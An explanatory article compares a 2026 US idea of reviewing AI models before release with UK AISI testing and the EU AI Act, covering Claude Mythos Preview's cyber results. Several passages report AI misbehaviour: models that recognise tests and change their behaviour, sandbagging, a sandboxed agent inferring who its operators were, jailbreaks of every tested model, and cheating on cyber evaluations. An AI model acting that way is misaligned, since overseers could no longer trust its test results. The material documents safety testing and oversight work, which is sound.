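# How the 2026 US idea of reviewing AI models before release compared with UK and EU oversight

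## Testing AI models before release: terms and starting points

In pre-release testing, people outside the company that built an AI model examine it before the public can use it. In 2026 the United States, Britain and the European Union each had some government oversight of the most capable AI models, but their approaches were quite different. On 4 May The New York Times reported that President Donald Trump's administration was considering a government review of new models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) described this as a sharp reversal of the administration's hands-off policy. Three days later negotiators in Brussels agreed to delay part of the EU's AI law. How similar the three approaches were depends on details that a word like "review" leaves out, and on where each government stood in April 2026, just before the news broke.

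### What an outside tester does

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model may write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. It is tested in large part because its developer doesn't know in advance everything it will be able to do.

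Britain's ministers spelled out what a tester should look for when they founded a state testing body. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) they named four areas:

- skills that would help someone do harm, for instance in hacking or in making biological weapons;
- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased answers;
- the strength of the model's safeguards;
- behaviour that could let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

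The developer gives the tester access to the unreleased model, and the tester sets it tasks in these areas. A finished model will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, so the tester learns something about the safeguard but very little about what the model could do if somebody got around it. Developers therefore frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the US standards agency, and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the testing body inside it.) Testers check the safeguards separately, by attacking the protected model and seeing what gets through. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unavailable to the public.

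Companies test their own models too. The UK government said it wanted a state tester as well because nobody outside the companies could verify their results, and because some tests of national security risks need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

A good test result does not prove that a model is safe. British ministers said from the start that their institute would not declare any system "safe", because tests may miss some of what a model can do. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently with real users.

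### Three distinctions

Government testing schemes differ in whether developers must take part and in what they must hand over. A company joins a voluntary scheme by signing an agreement, while a law or an official order obliges it to take part in a compulsory one. If the company only has to report the results of its own tests, the government learns only about the tests the company ran. If it must submit the model itself, government testers can choose what to test.

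Whether a tester can block a release is separate from whether testing is compulsory. A law could require every developer to submit its models and still let the company decide whether to release them. An advisory tester reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to do. AISI, the British institute (now called the AI Security Institute), is advisory. The UK government described it as "not a regulator" and gave it no responsibility for release decisions. An aviation authority, by contrast, can keep a new aircraft on the ground by withholding a certificate. The word "vetting", which AFP used in its headline, could describe either advisory testing or testing with the power to block a release.

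Rules can apply to a model or to a use of AI, and the EU's 2024 AI Act contains both kinds. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) summarises the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The rules on general-purpose models put duties on the company that provides a model, whatever its customers do with it, and add further duties for the most capable models. The rules on high-risk systems cover AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or policing, and AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be a high-risk system, while a frontier model comes under the general-purpose rules even if no employer uses it. If an employer's ranking software runs on a frontier model, both sets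 of rules apply, one to the model and the other to the software. Pre-release testing of frontier models belongs with the rules for models.

### Where the three governments stood in April 2026

The United States had tried compulsory reporting and dropped it. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning large general models that could pose serious security risks (Section 4.2, Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously.

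Until officials worked out a better definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full theoretical speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Section 4.2 did not require companies to submit models to government testers or wait for permission before releasing them.

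After Biden's order, the government set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including this one. The institute survived, and on 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that it would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and gave CAISI the extra task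 of resisting burdensome foreign rules on American technology. He kept its core work of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In April 2026, CAISI had agreements and experience, but it could not require developers to submit models for testing, and it could not block a model's release.

Britain's approach was voluntary and advisory from the beginning. Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), later renamed the AI Security Institute, on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. AISI grew out of a government taskforce that had spent four months assembling a team, and was assigned to test frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By early February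 2024, AISI reported that it had begun testing models before their release.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, changed the S in AISI from "Safety" to "Security". The institute's work narrowed somewhat, although Kyle said it "won't change". The founding plan had included tests for bias, but the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. That left mainly weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The US renamed its own institute less than four months later, which left the two bodies concentrating on much the same dangers.

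Unlike the US and the UK, the EU had a statute, though only part of it was in effect. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. *Application of the AI Act*, a guide by the Belgian regulator BIPT, gives the dates as they stood before any delay. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Rules for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas were due on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Companies that provided frontier models in the EU therefore already had legal duties in April 2026, but enforcement was not due to start until August, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

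Before the high-risk rules began to apply, companies were waiting for technical standards that would explain in detail how to comply. The two European organisations writing the standards had missed their August 2025 deadline, as the European Commission acknowledged. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that would, among other things, give companies more time. Talks lasted several months, until the agreement of May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

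### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. This was mainly because of what the model could do with software vulnerabilities, the flaws in programs that let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the programs' developers, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

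*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a short instruction that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. Working on its own, the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check the guess, and wrote a report with a demonstration. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

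Finding a flaw is only half of an attack. The attacker also needs an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw, and here the jump from the previous generation was very large. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had tried several hundred times to exploit flaws that it had found in the Firefox browser, and succeeded twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal training in security asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. What worried the company most, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, wrote afterwards, was that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into a complete one. (AISI ran tests of its own and found the model stronger than its predecessors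 but unreliable against well-defended networks, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports.)

Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. This matters for the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses. Nobody had designed the model as a hacking tool, so a rule based only on an AI product's intended use would have caught little, and the skill had to be found by testing the model.

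The restricted launch was called Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws. Attackers could use the same skill just as well, and at the time of the announcement more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. A general release would have immediately given everyone the means to find them. Anthropic wanted time to develop better safeguards, and it later built its Claude Fable models to offer abilities of this level more widely, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

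Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, but the company itself decided to withhold the model, which was uncomfortable for governments. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) makes clear that the company's own safety policy did not require this, and CAISI had no power to require it. Withholding the model also could not keep such abilities out of circulation for long. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in these abilities, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

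Mythos Preview was the immediate catalyst, according to AFP's account of the New York Times report, but the White House was also under pressure from growing public worry about jobs, energy costs and mental health, and from concern in both parties in Congress. Officials feared the political fallout from a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack. They also wanted to know whether such models could be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. These two motives call for somewhat different kinds of review. Fear of an attack is a reason to check models before release and perhaps withhold them, while interest in using them is a reason to get early access, even to models that are never released.

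## 4 to 6 May 2026: a US review that could resemble Britain's

On 4 May 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials were discussing an executive order on AI. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal government, and it needs no vote in Congress. The order under discussion would create a working group of officials and technology executives to look at ways of overseeing new models, possibly including a formal government review. Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) noted the same day that White House officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of their plans the week before.

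On this account, a review would happen only if Trump signed the order and the working group then chose a review over any other options it considered. The White House would not confirm that an order was coming. One official called talk of it "speculation" and said any announcement would come from the president.

Officials also hadn't settled how far a review should go. Axios reported that some wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. That would help officials worried about a cyberattack less than agencies hoping to use the models, because a company could hear the government's objections and release the model anyway.

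Biden's order made companies report the results of their own tests, whereas Trump's officials were now discussing a review by the government. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* was therefore only partly right to describe all this as the revival of a Biden-era idea. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* at first credited Biden with independent government tests, and now carries a correction.

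### The sentence about Britain

The comparison with Britain rests on one sentence in the Times by Tripp Mickle and three colleagues, which Platformer quoted in full. The reporters wrote that the working group would probably consider a number of approaches. Citing people in the tech industry and the administration, they added that a review "could be similar to one being developed in Britain", which had assigned "several government bodies to ensure that A.I. models meet certain safety standards".

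The wording is cautious. "Could" leaves open whether anyone in Washington had chosen the British process or only mentioned it, and "being developed" means that the process was unfinished and still changing. The reporters cited no document and no British official.

The description of Britain is harder to accept. Saying that bodies "ensure" models meet standards suggests inspectors who can pass or fail a model, but AISI was founded as an adviser. The wording could also mean only that several agencies would share the work, as they might in Washington, and perhaps that is all the sources meant. The comparison would then cover who examines a model, but not what happens if they object to what they find.

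Other outlets were soon less cautious about the comparison with Britain. Engadget's *The White House is considering tighter regulation of new AI models*, one of the earliest retellings, still credited the Times and warned that the whole idea might fizzle. But it said Washington could "mimic" what was "currently happening" in Britain, where "multiple layers of oversight" confirmed that models met safety standards. This described a process still in development as a working one, and the word "layers" suggests that a model has to get through the several bodies one after another. Gamereactor's *The White House considers tighter regulation for new AI models* took the phrase about layers from Engadget and left out the words that attributed the comparison to the Times.

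By early morning in Washington on 5 May, Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) had gone further. It described a White House plan, "modeled after Britain's approach", for officials to review new releases to ensure that they met safety standards. Semafor credited this to the Times too, though the Times had described one option among several and only a possible similarity to Britain's approach. The phrase "modeled after" is the most important change because it presents a resemblance that somebody noticed as a choice that the White House had made.

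Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* wrote that the review system under consideration "resembles the UK's approach". It identified that approach with AISI, which it described as evaluating frontier models against safety benchmarks before deployment. This comparison is more useful than the description of layers because AISI did test models before release, but it also reduces several British government bodies to one. The newsletter Superintelligence made the strongest claim, that the structure under discussion "deliberately mirrors" the AISI framework, "according to multiple reports". Engadget, Gamereactor and Semafor had all credited the Times, so their reports repeated the same sentence and were not independent evidence.

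### A Pentagon plan and three new agreements

Axios had meanwhile learned that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was discussing a different plan, a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. ONCD had also held two meetings the previous week, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. Two people familiar with the matter said the framework was fairly far along, and one said work on it had started before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

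These tests would have protected the government as a customer. As Axios described the framework, a company whose model did badly might lose public-sector business, but it could still sell the model to everyone else. Tech Brew's *The AI laissez-faire era may be over* combined the two plans, describing a formal review of models before release with the Pentagon "reportedly tapped to lead that testing", and added in brackets that the UK government was working on something similar. The Times's sources had compared the possible review of new models with Britain's approach, and Axios had not mentioned Britain in connection with the Pentagon plan.

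On Tuesday 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They were the only part of that week's news that was already settled. CAISI would test the companies' models before public release, assess them again afterwards, and carry out joint research. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, would give regular feedback, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments.

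The agreements supported "voluntary product improvements", so if CAISI found a problem, the company would decide what to do about it. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* pointed out that the arrangement was voluntary from the start and that CAISI had no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff.

CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described both partnerships as "ongoing". Five large American developers therefore had some form of agreement with CAISI, regardless of what happened to the executive order.

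The administration did not disclose the specific terms or any controls it expected to impose in response to test results, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website, The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported, citing Reuters.

It was also unclear whether CAISI, the government's own testing institute, would have a part in the bigger plan, though it had already evaluated unreleased models. Its new director, Chris Fall, had only just arrived. His predecessor, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that industry sources told the Times the administration had sidelined CAISI, and that under one option the National Security Agency, ONCD and the Director of National Intelligence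 would oversee the review instead.

Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI and AISI on the same day. It would work with the Americans on better methods for adversarial testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model. With the British it would study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. This is firmer evidence of a likeness between the two countries than anything in the Times's sentence, but it also makes that sentence more puzzling. If the sources meant voluntary testing by a government institute, the United States already had that and needed no executive order for it. AISI as it was founded was a poor example of anything stricter.

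### Mixed messages from the White House

On 5 May Politico reported that the White House had floated an order creating a "vetting regime", under which AI companies would need the government's approval before releasing models, as The Hill recounted later that week. That went well beyond first access. Politico's reporting was separate, so the stricter possibility did not come only from careless retelling.

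On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, Trump's National Economic Council director, seemed to confirm it. He said officials were studying "possibly an executive order" under which future models would have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was vaguer, speaking of letting companies innovate but saying the government's job was "maintaining safety", according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

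The administration began to retreat that night, when Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*, drawing on Politico, presented the post as an attempt to reassure the industry, which had spent nearly a day worrying about Hassett's remark. Taken literally, the post does not rule out a compulsory review, since a government can inspect every company's models without favouring any of them.

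In a Politico report of 7 May, a senior White House official said the administration wanted partnership with AI companies rather than more regulation, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Governance News*. Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump administration is moving away from tighter AI regulation* described aides as trying to calm fears of mandatory federal testing for advanced models. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, also played down Hassett's remark, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

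Before most of the confusion arose, Axios reported that economic and technology advisers disliked anything that might complicate the release of new models, while national security officials feared a major AI-enabled attack. This division probably explains much of the confusion, although Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, made the strictest public statement of the week. A former Trump White House official gave The Hill a simpler explanation, that nobody was clearly in charge of the agenda.

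### Would the review be compulsory?

The White House had published no draft order by the end of 6 May. Officials had talked about a working group, a formal review, first access to models and a Pentagon-led programme for governments' own use of AI, but had formally proposed none of these. It was also unclear whether companies would have to take part.

The passages that Platformer quoted from the Times do not settle whether the review would be compulsory. They leave the question open because a formal review can be voluntary, and even first access without a power to block release could be required. Many readers of other coverage would have thought the review was to be compulsory. AFP wrote that the administration was "considering requiring" oversight before release, The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* described an order "to require government review", and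 Tom's Hardware put "mandatory" in its headline.

Politico's report of 5 May and Hassett's remark are the best evidence for a compulsory scheme. They show that some people in the White House were considering one, but not that Trump had agreed to it. The retreat suggests that the idea had powerful opponents.

A president probably could not force AI companies into such a review alone, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The obvious tool was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic in February. But the analysis found that making a company disclose a model does not clearly fall within the act's powers. Congress could supply the missing authority. On the day of its report, the Times also published an article by Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump, and Ben Buchanan,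 a former adviser to Biden, who asked Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims, as Tom's Hardware noted.

Hatheway argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a working group including the companies under review would not be independent. Platformer reported that other critics worried the administration would block the release of models it considered "woke", or threaten to do so to extract favours. Giving reviewers the power to block a release would answer Hatheway's first complaint but make the other critics' fear much more serious.

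The government could put pressure on a developer even without a formal review. It was already opposing Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview from roughly 50 companies to 120, citing security. According to Axios, the leading developers saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". A developer under that kind of pressure may well hand over its models without an order. In the order he signed on 2 June, Trump asked developers to submit their models voluntarily, Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported.

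## How Britain tested AI models in spring 2026

In spring 2026 AISI was still a voluntary and advisory tester, as it had been at its founding. No British law required companies to submit models, and AISI could not stop a release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in reply to a parliamentary question about compulsory tests that AISI worked "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A few months earlier, Feryal Clark had answered a question for the government about giving AISI statutory powers. She said that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, meaning wherever a business or public body uses them (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

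Instead of legal powers, AISI had a good deal of money and a staff that developers took seriously.

### Budget and staff

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It had £66 million for the financial year ending in March 2026 and a planned £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). Its planned budget therefore fell by about 9% in April 2026, a month before the White House's interest in the British approach became news.

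The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) compared AISI's £360 million in government backing with the roughly $10 million that CAISI would receive that year. This overstates the gap, because at £60 million a year the British figure must cover about six years. At the newspaper's exchange rate, AISI had about $80 million a year, or eight times as much as CAISI.

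The institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), as well as policy and operations staff. Its staff came from universities, the intelligence agencies and AI companies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Staff below the senior leaders earned at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many employees had turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. The institute also had priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which matters because long tests use a lot of computing power.

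### How AISI got access to a model

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with AI developers, which set out what both sides intend to do but normally can't be enforced in court. The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all included commitments to work with AISI (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Late in 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to a research partnership that covered shared data and joint publications. Microsoft's agreement followed on 5 May 2026.

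AISI could not test every model. In its early guidance, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, explained that it chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful abilities. It considered how much computing power had gone into training a model and how many people would be able to use it. In practice, it concentrated on models likely to equal or beat the best available. AISI admitted that computing power is an imperfect guide and that it could miss a dangerous model this way.

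In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the institute listed what it needed from a developer:

- the version that the company plans to release, and a "helpful only" version without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests;
- the ability to switch other safeguards on and off;
- the ability to fine-tune the model, which means giving it some extra training on a particular subject;
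- regular conversations with the company's own testers, including their results.

These were requests, and a company could agree to less. It is also unclear how much AISI learned about how the models were made. On its website, the institute promised "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers received no information about how companies trained and created the top models. Both could be true if the companies outlined their methods but withheld the details. Those details would give an outside tester a better idea of where to look for problems.

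AISI protected developers' secrets by using a code name for each main company and another for each pre-release test, and by letting only staff on a named list see the material. To protect its own test questions, AISI wanted guarantees that developers would not log them. A company that knew the questions could prepare its next model for them, even by accident, and the results would then mean very little.

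### What the testers did

AISI mainly studied cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and the strength of safeguards. It also studied whether chatbots can change people's opinions, in one case with more than 76,000 participants.

The cheapest method is to ask the model a large set of questions. In biology, for example, the model answers open-ended questions and a second model marks the answers against a guide written by experts. Human experts also mark a sample to check that the second model agrees with them. For agent tests, the staff give the model tools and let it work through a long task alone. Specialists may then take the model through the steps of a particular crime, or give it a broad goal and see how far it gets. The most expensive method is a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing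 tools such as internet search. This method comes closest to showing whether the model makes somebody more dangerous than they already were, which is what a government really cares about.

AISI could not do all of this for every model, so in 2024 it was piloting three levels of testing. The light level was automated and took one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If it showed a worrying increase in ability, the standard level added another one to two weeks of manual work and some specialist testing. A big jump in ability could then lead to several weeks of intensive work. All three levels would probably take more than a month, and a developer with a launch date might not wait. AISI called the levels an ideal still under development. It did not yet know how reliably the light level would identify the models that needed harder tests, and any model it missed would not get them.

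Before they received the model, the staff saved time by writing down the methods, the comparisons they would make and the general form of the conclusions, and by reviewing a draft of the report. Scientists call this preregistration, and it also makes it harder for a tester to choose whichever measure gives the most striking result.

Loss of control is harder to test than hacking, because testers want to know whether a model would misbehave without being told to. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had built tests for early signs that a model could copy itself, and had tried ways to detect "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. On 27 April 2026 it published an update on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A week earlier it had reported on an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed-off part of its research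 platform. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can find out this much has a good chance of telling a test from real use.

To test safeguards, specialists tried to get models to give help they should refuse, using both hand-written and automated requests. They got past the protections of every system they tested, but Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a method that works across many forbidden requests rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations. In May 2026 The New York Times described a similar result for OpenAI's newest chatbot, which took the team about six hours. Such a delay will deter a casual user much more than a determined group with expertise.

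### What happened to the findings

Xander Davies, who led the team that attacked safeguards, told The New York Times that developers try to fix the problems AISI shares with them and then report back. According to Beaumont, work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks had turned up dozens of weaknesses by the end of 2025. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before the launch. This is probably the best evidence that advice without legal force can change a product. But OpenAI could fix these weaknesses without giving up its launch, so the example tells us less about what would happen if AISI found a problem that nobody could fix quickly.

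The public learned much less than the developers did. AISI said at the start that it would publish only selected results, withholding commercial secrets and anything that touched on national security, and that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, but up to early May 2026 its blog had only about five posts whose titles or summaries announced results for named models. These models included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it tested jointly with its American counterpart in 2024. AISI also released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, for anyone to use, but this doesn't reveal the most sensitive questions or all the answers. CEPA is therefore too generous in claiming that the institute publishes its methods and findings instead of keeping them to itself.

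The AI Security Institute published some results only in combined form. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, drew on two years of tests and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The report showed that models in general were becoming more capable, which could help a government plan ahead but not help somebody decide whether to trust a particular model.

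### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* six days after Anthropic announced the model. The evaluation covers two kinds of test.

The simpler kind is a "capture the flag" challenge, a common exercise in computer security. Staff hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to get the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either gets the flag or doesn't. AISI's challenges had four levels of difficulty, from one meant for technical people without security training to expert. For the two harder levels, AISI averaged the results of five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long the model can keep working. Mythos Preview succeeded 73%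 of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

A real attack requires many such skills, used in the right order. AISI built practice networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

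Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could succeed, but give only a rough idea of how often. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

The second range, "Cooling Tower", involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, getting stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computing. Because the model had barely had the chance to attack industrial equipment, AISI did not conclude that it was bad at doing so.

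AISI concluded from these successes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. In the tests, AISI's staff had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because it had not tested that. The limit of 100 million tokens probably made the model look weaker than it was, since its performance was still improving when it reached the limit and a rich attacker could pay for more.

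Some later accounts left out these limits. CEPA wrote that AISI had warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". The evaluation contains no such finding, and Mythos failed to complete the range that most resembled critical infrastructure.

AISI also set no pass mark in the evaluation and gave no opinion on whether Anthropic should release the model. Its practical advice was for other organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs.

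### GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos

AISI also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and described it as one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. In mid-May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had by then supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 attempts | not completed |
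| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | not completed |

GPT-5.5 did as well on "The Last Ones" as the version of Mythos Preview that had drawn so much attention a month earlier. The newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three for each of the other two, but that difference could easily be luck. Its three completions of "Cooling Tower" are stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before. They also show a weakness of testing a model once before release, since the April result was out of date within weeks even though the model's name had not changed.

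The same comparison used a measure called a time horizon, which is how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It ran each model on all the tasks with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

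In November 2025 AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a rate that would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

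It couldn't measure them properly either. The longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth too when AISI removed the token limit. A test that a model nearly always passes can show that the model is very good, but not how good. AISI was building harder ranges with active defences. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the flag by a route the designers did not intend, its score may measure something other than the skill they meant to test.

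### "Several government bodies"

The official accounts describe only AISI as testing frontier models before release. The Times wrote in May that Britain had assigned several government bodies to ensure that models met safety standards. There were several bodies, but they did different jobs.

DSIT paid for AISI, set policy and answered for it in Parliament. AISI is part of DSIT, so the two are not separate checks on a model. According to a 2025 letter from DSIT, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was the government's technical authority on cyber security, including AI security. AISI used its tests to work out how fast the threat was growing, while NCSC published advice for businesses and ran Cyber Essentials, a scheme that helps organisations protect themselves against common attacks. According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, AISI also had a criminal misuse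 team that worked with the Home Office, the interior ministry. AISI shared some of its private research with other government agencies.

Regulators became involved later, when somebody used AI in their field. The medicines regulator, for instance, oversees AI tools that help doctors diagnose patients, and financial regulators oversee banks. In January 2026 the House of Lords heard that these existing regulators would draw on AISI's findings, according to the UK Parliament's *Superintelligent AI*. This connects model testing to the rules on how models are used, but access to AISI's findings does not give a regulator the power to keep a frontier model off the market.

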